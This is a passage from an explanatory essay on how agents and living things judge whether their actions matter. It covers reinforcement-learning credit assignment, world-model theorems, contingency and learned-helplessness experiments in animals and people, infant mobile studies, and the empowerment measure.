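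Li and colleagues lengthened their skill-and-luck test to 100 steps to find out whether the credits also speed up learning. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the luck branch, a coin toss near the start determines whether the agent gets a reward of similar size, and no later action matters. The best policy is to take the skill branch and get the last action right, which earns twice the average return of the luck branch. But an agent that starts out choosing at random gets the last action right only half the time, so both branches initially have the same average return.

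Li and colleagues ran their method, PPO, REINFORCE and eight earlier credit assignment methods on this task, with 50 runs for each condition and up to 3,000 episodes per run. A run succeeded if the agent gave the best action a probability above 0.9, at every point where the action mattered, for 200 episodes in a row. When the rewards had no added noise, several of the other methods matched or beat theirs, because their method used only one replay per episode and so made slightly inaccurate estimates. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, or nearly 30 over a whole episode, their method did best. All the others got worse, and PPO and REINFORCE failed.

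In a related task, only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The replay method succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58 per cent for REINFORCE and 5 per cent for PPO. Replaying doubles the number of simulated steps per episode, but the method needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO, so it used about half as many steps in total.

The advantage was less clear when every action mattered. In a task like a combination lock, the agent must make up to 25 correct choices in a row, and at each one it can instead take a smaller reward and stop. Every run began with a recording of one successful episode. The performance of all the other methods had collapsed by the time the lock reached 15 steps. The replay method worked on longer locks, though less reliably as they grew, and only if it prioritised replaying the episodes in which actions had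 made the most difference. It used 16 replays per episode, and lost its lead once these counted towards the total.

The method works only in a simulator that can return to an earlier state. An agent in the real world can't replay a moment, so it has to use other moments to estimate what its action contributed.

### Learning from somebody else's actions

The Q-learning formula does not depend on who chose the action, so an agent could in principle learn the value of pressing by watching another agent press and wait. But it may learn much more slowly than the active agent, which chooses when to press, even if both use the same algorithm and learn from exactly the same results in the same order.

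Suppose the active agent already has correct estimates. It waits once in every 200 moments, as an experiment, and presses the rest of the time. The passive agent starts with an estimate of 0.9 for waiting. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs to see about seven waits to bring this estimate below 0.7, which takes about 1,400 moments. If it could act, it would wait at once because waiting looks best, and would correct its error in about seven moments. Acting on a mistaken estimate produces the evidence that corrects it, but a passive agent sees only the results of the other agent's choices.

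If each action had a separate estimate, as in this example, the passive agent would eventually correct its estimates. A neural network shares its parameters across situations, so an update for a common action also changes the estimates for rare ones and can undo earlier corrections. In a task with several steps, Q-learning can also spread the error. It values each new state by the highest estimate for any action there, so the estimate of 0.9 for waiting would inflate the estimates for the actions that lead to the button.

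### Must a capable agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. For these agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. Reinforcement learning agents that store only values or policies had seemed to support his view.

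Their proof extracts these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent with the button must choose between two goals. It can step left and then get a reward from at most k of its next 100 presses, or step right and then get a reward from more than k of them. A competent agent steps left if k is 90 and right if k is 50. Its choice switches when k is near 70, which shows that a press is rewarded about 70 per cent of the time. The same procedure works for any transition and doesn't require looking inside the agent.

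The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and choose without randomness. For every goal made of up to n steps in sequence, or of alternatives between such sequences, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in each recovered probability P is then at most

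√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.065. If the agent is only half as successful as possible (δ = 0.5), this limit rises to 0.092. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it reaches a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If a press breaks the dispenser one time in a thousand, the limit for n = 101 is about 0.0045, several times the probability of a break, so the agent's model may contain almost no information about this danger.

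An agent that only has to reach its goals on the next step does not need a model of the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its policy cannot be used to narrow down those probabilities. For example, an agent that wants a reward from its next action should choose the action with the higher reward rate, whether the two rates are 0.7 and 0.5 or 0.02 and 0.01.

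They also tried the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and do not see the full state. For random choices, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nothing could be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough to recover the model.

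Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it may seem. The goals in the proof refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The goals also have no time limit, so the agent uses its knowledge only to choose its first action, after which moving at random works as well as any other strategy. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could succeed without knowing the hidden environment.

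These theorems show that the information is present in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorems would also hold for an agent that had memorised the right choice for every pair of goals. A recovered model may also lack some causal information, because it gives the probability that an action changes two things together but not whether one change caused the other. An earlier paper, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), proves that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment. But that proof covers only tasks such as prediction, where the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it leaves out agents that must learn the effects of their own actions.

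### What a single reward leaves out

The agents in the 2025 theorem and its extension can pursue any of a large set of goals on request. An agent trained on one reward usually can't, so its choices reveal less about the environment. Letcher and colleagues ask how much one can recover about the environment from the agent's Q-values instead. In a maze with no randomness, where only reaching the exit earns a reward, a square's value depends on its distance from the exit. One can tell from the Q-values whether a move brings the agent closer to the exit, but not which of two equally distant squares it leads to.

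Training on more goals helps because each goal g adds an equation for the same unknown probabilities:

Q(s,a,g) = Σ P(s′ | s,a) [ r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g) ]

Suppose an action can lead to three states, for which the term in brackets is 0, 1 and 2 under one goal. A Q-value of 1 could mean that the action always leads to the second state, or that it leads to the first and third half the time each. A second goal, for which the terms are 0, 1 and 0, distinguishes these cases because its Q-value is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

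Letcher and colleagues prove that if the result of every action is certain and the number of states is finite, a single goal is enough for almost every reward function, because almost all reward functions give each state a different value. The maze is an exception because it rewards only one square. If any state might follow any other at random, the agent generally needs as many goals as there are states. In some environments with random results, no single reward function is enough, even with the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor.

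P-learning recovers the model in practice by reversing Q-learning. It keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until the values are consistent with it. The test agent had learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its Q-values were quite inaccurate, with a squared error equal to 57 per cent of the natural variation, but the error of the recovered model was only about 0.01 per cent. Policies trained entirely inside this model did almost as well as possible on new goals, including reaching a given speed, although the original agent had trained only on positions.

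They also trained two agents to drive a simulated car up a hill, one with goals for the car's position and the other with goals for its speed. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth, so they shared most of their errors. Among agents that moved an arm and had networks of different sizes, those that earned higher returns almost always had more accurate models.

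This is good evidence that values can contain more knowledge of the environment than the agent's behaviour shows, at least in small simulated tasks. Letcher and colleagues have not tested P-learning on very large environments, and their theory does not cover agents that see only part of the state. The method also needs the agent's policy, its reward functions and its Q-values. A REINFORCE agent has no Q-values, and once it nearly always presses the button, its parameter θ shows which action earns a reward more often but not how often either one does.

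## How do animals and people judge whether their actions matter?

Researchers can read an artificial agent's Q-values to see what it has learned. Psychologists studying rats or infants must rely mostly on behaviour, so they change how much an action affects an outcome and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Free rewards

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. In a contingency degradation experiment, the researcher adds free food until food is as likely to arrive without a press as with one. The difference between these two probabilities, ΔP, is then zero, although food may follow a press as often as before. If the rat now presses less, its behaviour depends on more than how often food follows a press.

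Free pellets can also reduce pressing because they make a rat less hungry and because eating them leaves less time for the lever. One way to control for this is to use two levers, as in *Behavioral flexibility and gut microbiome as potential predictors of oral oxycodone self-administration* (2026). Presses on one lever keep earning pellets, while the pellets for the other arrive every 30 to 40 seconds whatever the animal does. The researchers then count presses on both levers in a session without pellets. *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control* (2026) describes another control, a comparison group of mice that keeps earning its food.

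In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons…*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied mice that had learned to press for pellets. Pressing then stopped working, and pellets arrived at random, every 80 seconds on average. The researchers counted visits to the food tray to check the animals' appetite. Over eight days the mice pressed less but visited the tray as often as before, so they still wanted the food. However, presses no longer produced any food in this version, so a mouse that tracked only how many of its presses were rewarded would also have pressed less.

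Molinero and colleagues' task rules out that explanation, because the tally stayed at 0.6 while ΔP fell to −0.3. But a fall in responding does not prove that people or animals have estimated ΔP, because a REINFORCE agent would also press less, and it stores neither of the two reward rates that ΔP compares.

Chen and colleagues measured two chemical signals in the mice's striatum, a brain region that helps to select actions. Dopamine rose when food arrived. Acetylcholine dipped and rebounded after a press, even when the press had only a 50 per cent chance of producing food and produced none. After eight days of degradation, the acetylcholine pattern no longer followed presses, and they conclude that it represents the contingency. But it still followed the free pellets, which the mice had done nothing to cause, so contingency probably doesn't fully explain it.

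Psychologists also use contingency degradation to detect habits, which are actions that a familiar situation triggers regardless of their results. A habit should persist after the contingency changes, and some animal experiments have found that longer training makes this more likely. Molinero and colleagues tested for the same effect in three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 human volunteers. Over three days, the volunteers practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in six. Then the contingency changed so that responding made them lose rewards. Before the change, volunteers in the largest experiment responded in 91 per cent of the available one-second windows for both actions. Afterwards, they responded in 40 per cent for the heavily practised action and 38 per cent for the other. The evidence favoured no effect of extra practice in all three experiments, though only by about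 4.5 to 1 in the main comparison of the largest.

This is evidence against the test rather than against habits. The volunteers had to hold back a response that people find easy to control, and earlier studies found signs of habits after similar training when people had about half a second to respond. Persistent responding is also hard to interpret. The volunteers who kept responding tended to be those who mistakenly believed that it still earned coins, so they were still pursuing the reward. Where responding costs nothing, someone who wants rewards should respond just as often at a ΔP of 0.3 as at 0.6. Molinero and colleagues make this objection to an earlier study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which treated persistent responding at a weak but positive contingency as a sign of habit.

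### The same shocks, with and without control

The best-known example of animals that stop trying comes from research on dogs. The research began in the 1960s, when two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania discovered by accident that some dogs would not escape electric shocks, although they only had to jump over a low barrier (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023, *From helplessness to controllability*). The dogs had earlier received 64 pairings of a tone and a shock in a different box. Steven Maier and Martin Seligman, then students in the same laboratory, set out to explain the dogs' behaviour.

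Their experiment had three groups. Dogs in the escape group could end each shock by pressing a panel. The researchers paired each of them with a dog in the yoked group, whose shocks began at the same moment and ended when its partner pressed the panel. The two dogs received identical shocks, but only one controlled them. A third group received no shocks. In the box with the barrier, the yoked dogs failed to learn to escape, while the escape group did as well as the third group. Researchers have since adapted this yoked comparison to language models.

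Shock alone could not explain the difference, so Maier and Seligman proposed that animals learn the contingency between their actions and the end of a shock. For the yoked dogs this contingency was zero whatever they did, so in their account the dogs learned that their actions didn't matter. This departed from the behaviourism of the time, which held that a reward strengthens whatever response comes just before it. An animal that learned only in that way could not tell an action that ends shocks from one that happens to coincide with their ending.

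On this theory, a dog that expected no relief had less reason to try, and what it had already learned made it harder to notice that jumping worked. The theory also predicted that dogs with earlier experience of escapable shocks would resist the effect, and they did. Maier and Seligman called this immunisation.

Some findings did not fit the theory. The yoked animals recovered within two or three days, although a belief about control should last longer. They also changed in ways unrelated to escape, such as sleeping badly and eating less. *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* notes that Maier and Seligman revised their theory in 2016 in light of brain research. They now hold that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that an animal can learn that it has control.

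The three-group experiment fits both theories. Under the original theory, the yoked dogs learned something that the escape group did not. Under the new one, the escape group learned something that cancelled the effects of shock, and the unshocked dogs had no effects to cancel. To tell the theories apart, researchers had to study the brain, mostly in rats that could stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel.

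Inescapable shock strongly activates serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. If researchers destroy the nucleus or inhibit these neurons, inescapable shock no longer makes rats passive. If they activate the neurons with drugs and give no shocks, the rats behave as though they had received inescapable shocks. This result is the strongest evidence for the revision, since those rats had no uncontrollable shocks to learn from.

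The dorsal raphe nucleus probably doesn't work out whether an animal's actions affect outcomes. It has only about 30,000 neurons in a rat and lacks the necessary information about movement and touch. Nearly all its direct input from the cortex comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, which Baratta and colleagues believe detects control and then dampens the raphe response. Learning control also changes how the prefrontal cortex responds to later shocks, which would explain immunisation, the protection that earlier control gives against the effects of later uncontrollable shocks.

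Rats release as much stress hormone after escapable shocks as after inescapable ones, and both kinds make them like sugar water less and run less on a wheel. So control does not simply make shocks less unpleasant. Baratta and colleagues conclude that it affects only the behaviours that depend on particular brain circuits. Most of the evidence comes from male rats.

*The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021) reports a similar pattern in people. Volunteers who had repeatedly heard unpleasant sounds they could not prevent tried less often to avoid a new one, and later experience of control restored their efforts. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) reviews research linking a sense of control to more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and less in the dorsal raphe nucleus.

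### Infants and mobiles

If animals learn control, people start learning it early. The psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier studied infants lying under a mobile that moved when they kicked. Xu and Triesch (2026) summarise the results in *Infants and Mobiles*. Infants two or three months old kicked more while their kicks moved the mobile. When the experimenter disconnected it, they often kicked even harder for a while before slowing down, a pattern called an extinction burst.

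Reinforcement alone can explain why infants kick more when kicking moves a mobile. If the mobile's movement is a reward, an infant will repeat whatever comes before it. The burst of kicking when the mobile stops responding is harder to explain, because kicks that are no longer rewarded should become less common at once. One study recorded the brain activity of infants aged three to four and a half months when their movements stopped producing sights and sounds. Only infants whose brains showed a response typical of unexpected events went on to produce a marked burst of movement with the limb that had produced them.

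Xu and Triesch built a model in which an infant looks for causes instead of rewards. For each limb, the model learns the distribution of the mobile's movement m when the limb moves or stays still, p(m | a), and the overall distribution, p(m). The limb's influence is the distance between them:

C(m | a) = W₂( p(m | a), p(m) )

One way to calculate W₂, the Wasserstein distance, is to pair the values of the two distributions in order from lowest to highest, square the gaps, average them and take the square root. In the simulation, the mobile's movement is close to 5 when the connected leg moves and close to 0 otherwise. If the leg moves half the time, the overall distribution is half zeros and half fives. When this is paired with the distribution for a moving leg, which is all fives, half the gaps are 5 and the rest are zero, so the distance is √(25/2), or about 3.5. Keeping the leg still gives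 the same distance. For the other three limbs, p(m | a) and p(m) are the same, so the distance is zero.

The model then compares each limb's score with the average over all limbs:

P(limb k moves) = 1 / (1 + exp(C̄ − C_k))

If all the scores are equal, every limb moves half the time. If the connected leg scores 3.5 and the other limbs score zero, C̄ is about 0.9, so the connected leg next moves with probability 0.93 and each of the others with probability 0.29.

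Xu and Triesch produce the burst by adding a term for surprise, which is large when the mobile moves in a way to which the model assigned a low probability. After the disconnection, a kick that should have produced a movement of 5 produces one near 0. The surprise temporarily raises the leg's score, so the leg moves more. The same mechanism reproduced an experiment in which 64 infants aged seven to eight months vocalised more when their sounds brought a response and still more when the responses stopped.

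For comparison, Xu and Triesch simulated a plain reinforcement learner. It raised a limb's probability of moving by 1 per cent whenever the mobile then moved by more than 2.5, and lowered it by 0.5 per cent otherwise. Both models learned to kick in the ordinary task, but they differed in an inverted version, where the mobile moved by itself and stopped when the connected leg moved. The reinforcement learner suppressed that leg and moved the others more, while the causal model moved the connected leg more. The distance is still about 3.5 here, because it measures how much the leg changes the mobile's movement, regardless of direction.

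They also tested a version that scores a limb by how much it reduces the entropy of the mobile's movement. This version failed when moving the leg made the mobile swing unpredictably to one side or the other, because the leg's effect, though obvious, was to increase that entropy.

Xu and Triesch present the inverted case as a failure of reinforcement learning, but that depends on what the infant wants. An infant who enjoys watching the mobile move should keep the leg still, as the reinforcement learner does. The models differ in whether they assume infants seek movement or influence, and nobody has run the inverted experiment on infants. The other evidence for the causal model is modest. Xu and Triesch tuned the weight of the surprise term to fit the burst in Rovee-Collier's data and did not simulate the usual control condition, in which the mobile moves independently of the infant.

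### Actors and spectators

The infant model tests for an effect on one object. In many situations the next event also depends on the current state of the world, and a person has to separate that influence from their own. *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability* (Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a car. To predict where the car will go, the driver needs to take account of their own hands, whereas a worried passenger does better to ignore their own hands and watch the driver's.

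They argue that people run two predictive models side by side. The actor model predicts the next state from the current state and the person's own action, p(s′ | s, a). The spectator model uses the current state alone, p(s′ | s). If the actor model predicts better, the person's actions matter. In terms of entropy, the advantage is

H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A)

which information theorists call transfer entropy. It avoids a mistake that mutual information alone would allow. A weather forecaster's statements share a great deal of information with the next day's rain, but only because earlier weather influences both. Once the earlier weather is included in S, the forecaster's words add nothing to the prediction.

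To test how people judge whether their actions matter, Ligneul and colleagues had volunteers explore a small world with three states (a circle, a square and a triangle) and three actions (yellow, blue and magenta), two of which were available in each state. The next shape depended on the chosen colour under controllable rules and on the current shape under uncontrollable ones. The rules sometimes failed at random, and they changed without warning. After every six or seven moves, volunteers had to predict what would follow each of the two colours in a given shape. A volunteer who gave the same answer for both colours was treating the choice as irrelevant. Volunteers earned nothing by reaching any particular shape, so a wish for reward could not be mistaken for a sense of control.

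The actor model updates its probabilities after each move. The shape that appeared becomes more probable by a fraction α of the remaining distance to 1, and the others shrink to match:

p(s′ | s, a) ← p(s′ | s, a) + α(1 − p(s′ | s, a))

The spectator model does the same with p(s′ | s). A running average, Ω, then tracks how much better the actor model did:

Ω ← Ω + α_Ω [ p(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s) − Ω ]

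Suppose blue leads to the triangle 90 per cent of the time and yellow leads to the square 90 per cent of the time, with the other two shapes sharing the remaining 10 per cent in each case. If a volunteer picks the colours equally often, the spectator model gives the triangle a probability of 0.475. When blue produces the triangle, the actor model's probability for that shape is higher by 0.9 − 0.475 = 0.425. It is lower by the same amount when blue produces the square, and Ω settles at about 0.36. Under an uncontrollable rule, both models give the usual next shape a probability of 0.9, and Ω settles at zero. Someone using the right model can predict the next shape equally well in both cases, so the experiment can separate control from predictability.

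Ω also goes to zero if the volunteer always picks blue. The spectator model then has only the results of blue to learn from, so it predicts as well as the actor model. Like the agent that presses its button at every moment, a person who never varies their actions can't discover that those actions matter.

The last step turns Ω into a weight between 0 and 1:

ω = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Ω − threshold)))

The person's prediction is ω times the actor model's probability plus (1 − ω) times the spectator model's. With an Ω of 0.36, a threshold of 0.2 and a slope β of 20, ω is 0.96, and the predicted probability of a triangle after blue is 0.88. A higher threshold means the person needs more evidence before treating the world as controllable. Raising it to 0.4, with Ω and β unchanged, lowers ω to 0.32 and the prediction to 0.61.

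Ligneul and colleagues compared this account with a learner that has only the actor model, which can master every rule but adjusts more slowly when control comes and goes. The two-model account fitted volunteers' predictions better in all three experiments. In the first, with 50 volunteers, its accuracy in predicting whether someone would give different answers for the two colours was 72 per cent, slightly better than the 67 per cent for the actor model alone. Response times separately support the two-model account, because volunteers slowed down after events that either model predicted poorly, even when the researchers allowed for the other model.

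The third experiment linked this to helplessness. Of 54 volunteers, 27 could learn to avoid mild electric shocks by pressing the right one of six keys for each signal. Each of the other 27 was yoked to one of these volunteers and received the same shocks as that partner, whatever keys they pressed. Everyone then did the task with the shapes, without shocks. The yoked volunteers had a clearly higher threshold and relied more on the spectator model, especially those who had been more anxious beforehand. Their overall accuracy (61 per cent) was about the same as the other group's (65 per cent), so they had not just stopped trying.

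Most of this effect appears in quantities the researchers inferred by fitting the model. The direct measure, how often volunteers gave the same answer for both colours, only just reached significance in a one-sided test. The experiment also had no group without shocks, so its results cannot distinguish between the two theories of helplessness. Uncontrollable shocks may have raised one group's threshold, as Ligneul and colleagues suggest, or controllable shocks may have lowered the other's.

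### Does more effort buy more control?

Ligneul's volunteers either had control or lacked it, but outside the laboratory, control often depends on how much effort or money a person puts in. In *The resource elasticity of control*, Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2026) call this kind of control elastic. A cyclist has it, because pedalling harder shortens the journey. A bus passenger can choose a route but gains nothing by paying more than the fare. The distinction matters most after a failure, because a person should try harder only if more effort would help. People can overestimate control itself, as when someone exercises to grow taller, or its elasticity, as when a chess expert trains for weeks to beat a novice.

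They tested 514 people, 264 in an initial study and 250 in a replication, with a treasure hunt set on several planets. On each trip, a treasure worth 150 coins lay at one of two places. Players could walk for free, which led to the treasure 20 per cent of the time, or buy tickets for a vehicle that went to the treasure. The first ticket cost 40 coins and let the player board if the vehicle stopped. A second and third ticket cost 20 coins each and gave further chances to jump aboard as the vehicle moved away. Players learned where they ended up, but not which attempt to board had succeeded.

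If p is the chance of boarding with n tickets, the expected gain is

V(n) = 150 × (p + 0.2(1 − p)) − cost = 30 + 120p − cost

Walking is worth 30. One ticket is therefore worthwhile if it gives more than a one in three chance of boarding, and each extra ticket is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than one in six. On some planets one ticket was enough, on others only three tickets worked well, and on others no number of tickets did. Each player made 30 trips to one planet of each kind, and 30 to a planet where all four choices had the same value.

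Solomyak and colleagues compared two ways of learning. Both use Beta distributions, with counts a for evidence in favour and b for evidence against. The "controllability model" keeps a separate pair of counts for one, two and three tickets, as though they were unrelated actions. The "elastic controllability model" estimates three different quantities:

- C, the chance of boarding with the maximum of three tickets
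- M, the share of that control that requires at least one extra ticket
- F, the share of this elastic part that requires both extra tickets

It then calculates the chances of boarding:

P(1 ticket) = C(1 − M)

P(2 tickets) = C(1 − M) + CM(1 − F)

P(3 tickets) = C

Each trip adds one to the following counts:

| Result of the trip | Controllability model | Elastic controllability model |
|---|---|---|
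| 1 ticket, boarded | a for 1 ticket | a for C, b for M |
| 1 ticket, missed | b for 1 ticket | a for M |
| 2 tickets, boarded | a for 2 tickets | a for C, b for F |
| 2 tickets, missed | b for 2 tickets | a for M, a for F |
| 3 tickets, boarded | a for 3 tickets | a for C |
| 3 tickets, missed | b for 3 tickets | b for C |

In the elastic model, missing the vehicle with one ticket is no evidence against control, since more tickets might have worked, but missing it with three is evidence that nothing will work.

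The models disagree most after trips with three tickets, so every player's first five trips to a planet came with three free ones. (On one of the five, the treasure was within walking distance, so the result showed nothing about boarding.) Suppose both models begin with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which make all four choices equally good, and with counts of 2 and 1 behind the last figure. These are the values of each choice after four informative trips:

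| Choice | Four misses: controllability | Four misses: elastic | Four successes: controllability | Four successes: elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 ticket | 30 | 7 | 30 | 41 |
| 2 tickets | 30 | −4 | 30 | 47 |
| 3 tickets | −16 | −16 | 53 | 53 |

After four failures with three tickets, the controllability model has not lowered the value of buying one or two, so it would have to try those options to learn whether they work. The elastic model chooses to walk instead. After four successes with three tickets, the elastic model raises the value of every ticket option, while the controllability model updates only the value of buying three.

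The players behaved more like the elastic model. After failures with three tickets, they mostly walked, and after successes they were no less willing to buy one or two. On planets where nothing worked, they bought tickets on 47 per cent of trips, compared with 49 per cent for the fitted elastic model and 63 per cent for the controllability model. The formal comparison strongly favoured the elastic model in both studies. A Q-learner that linked numbers of tickets directly to rewards did far worse than either model.

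Players who failed with three tickets and then bought tickets again tended to buy three, which the model did not explain. Solomyak and colleagues suggest that these players wanted to find out whether control was possible at all before testing whether fewer tickets would be enough. The researchers added a parameter that raises the estimates of M and F after such failures, and the model's fit improved again. The explanation is plausible, but they chose this change after seeing the behaviour.

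The players also had a lot of help before the hunt. They made 90 practice trips, divided equally among the three kinds of planet, and messages told them which kind they had been visiting and whether extra tickets were a waste. The study shows that people can infer elasticity once they know that it varies, but it doesn't show whether they would think of that possibility themselves.

Players differed in what they assumed on arrival. Those who expected control wasted money on planets where they had none, while those who expected control to be elastic bought extra tickets where one was enough. The two assumptions were almost unrelated. Players who overrated elasticity tended to report feeling less in charge of their own actions, along with more symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder and social anxiety. This correlation was modest, at 0.33 for the best combination of measures in the pooled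 data, and none of the players had a psychiatric diagnosis. It also does not show whether wasting effort makes people feel less in charge or feeling less in charge makes them put in extra effort.

### Who caused the outcome?

Players in the treasure hunt could blame a missed vehicle only on their tickets or the planet. When another agent may have interfered, a person also has to judge how much of each outcome they caused. *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* (Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues, 2020) studied this in 90 people aged 7 to 25. Players repeatedly choose between two mines, one of which gives gold 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A hidden character intervenes on 30 per cent of turns. In one territory a robber replaces any gold with rocks, in another a millionaire puts gold in both mines, and in a third a sheriff leaves gold or rocks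 at random. After every turn, players say whether they think the character was responsible.

Bayes' rule gives the right answer. In robber territory, the better mine yields rocks with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the robber is responsible for 0.3/0.44 of those cases, or 68 per cent. Rocks should therefore lower a player's opinion of the mine by only about a third of the usual amount:

θ ← θ + α (1 − P(robber | outcome)) (r − θ)

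Here θ is the estimated chance of gold, and r is 1 for gold and 0 for rocks. The robber never causes gold, so gold counts in full. In the robber's territory, a learner that ignores the robber comes to value the better mine at 0.56, its actual rate of gold there. In the millionaire's territory, the same learner values it at 0.86. A learner that discounts correctly values it at 0.80 in both.

Players of all ages understood the characters, blaming the robber for rocks and crediting the millionaire with gold, and the youngest did this the most. But the age groups differed in how they chose mines. The best model for adults reduced learning in proportion to how often they said the character had intervened, which agrees with an earlier study of adults by Dorfman and colleagues. The best model for adolescents aged 13 to 17 also reduced learning, but it estimated the rate of intervention from the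 outcomes, not from their answers. For children aged 7 to 12, the best model was the plain learner, which treats every outcome as the result of the chosen mine.

The children could say who had caused an outcome, but apparently did not use that judgement when they learned from the outcome. Cohen and colleagues point out that the children may have been unsure of their judgements and so given them little weight. The best model also varied within each age group. Ignoring the characters is also only a small mistake in this game, because an intervention affects both mines alike. The gap between their rates of gold is 0.42 in every territory, so the plain learner still finds the better mine. The discounted estimate would matter more to a player who had to decide whether a mine would be worth keeping once the robber had left.

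Children also differ from adults in how they look for evidence of control. *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* (Raab, Foord and colleagues, 2022) turned the task with the shapes into a game about planes and islands, played by 90 people aged 8 to 25. One pilot's destination depends on the colour of the plane the player chooses, while the other pilot follows a fixed route. Players know both rules but not which pilot is flying. From the lighthouse island, the pink plane usually goes to the palm tree island with either pilot. The green plane usually goes to the volcano island with the first pilot and the palm tree island with the second, so only choosing green helps a player work out which pilot is flying.

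Players of all ages could tell the two pilots apart to some extent, and they improved with age. Older players were better at using the rules to pick the plane that would distinguish the pilots. Younger players relied more on evidence from random choices, which works with either pilot but takes longer. Growth in working memory statistically accounted for part of this change, perhaps because players have to keep both routes in mind to work out which plane to pick.

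## What does empowerment measure, and what does an agent that seeks it do?

The volunteers in these experiments judged how much control they had, but an agent can also look for situations that give it more. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed this as an all-purpose motive for agents that do not yet know what they will need. Money, high status among chimpanzees and a wide choice of moves in the board game Othello all increase the number of things one could do next. They called their measure of this potential "empowerment".

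### The definition

An agent's empowerment in state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Empowerment is based on I(A; S′ | s), the mutual information between the agent's action A and what it perceives afterwards, S′, when it starts in state s. This depends on p(a), the probability of each action, so empowerment is defined using the probabilities that make it largest. This maximum is the capacity of the communication channel from the agent's actions to its own sensors, which is the most information that can be sent through the channel per use despite noise.

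As before, the mutual information is the entropy of the result when the action is unknown minus its entropy when the action is known. These are the values for some simple devices, in bits:

| Device | Action unknown | Action known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable two-way switch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dial with four positions | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Switch that ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
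| Button with reward rates of 0.7 (press) and 0.5 (wait) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Wheel of fortune with eight equal segments | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Lamp that stays on whatever the agent does | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wheel has the most varied results, but the agent can't choose among them. The lamp is perfectly predictable but has only one result, so it would score zero even if the agent had a hundred ways of handling it.

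Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways an agent could choose its actions, so it measures what the agent could do. An agent that always leaves the switch on still has 1 bit of empowerment, although its actual choices carry no information. The transfer entropy that Ligneul and colleagues used is the same difference between entropies, but it is calculated from a person's actual choices, so it is zero for someone who always picks blue.

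*Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), points out that the definition also requires p(s′ | do(a)), the effect of setting the action from outside. In the earlier sprinkler example, the sprinkler and the rain share about 0.07 bits of information because both depend on the season. But turning the sprinkler on by hand does not change the rain, so the gardener has no empowerment over the rain.

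Finally, S′ includes only what the agent can perceive. A second 2005 paper, *Empowerment*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result of the firing, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

### Looking several moves ahead

One move rarely shows how good a position is. For example, an agent in an open field and an agent in a small room may have the same choices for their next step. Klyubin and colleagues therefore also define empowerment for sequences of n actions, where S′ is what the agent perceives after the last action.

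If each action sequence has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results the agent can reach. On an open grid where the agent can step in four directions or stay put, five moves can take it to any of 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues put a box on this grid. A fixed box blocked some paths and reduced empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose among about 220 combined positions of itself and the box. In a maze of 100 cells, five-move empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells).

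An agent that seeks empowerment moves towards the states with the highest empowerment, such as the junctions of a maze or a cell beside a movable box. It also avoids death, because afterwards all actions have the same result and empowerment is zero.

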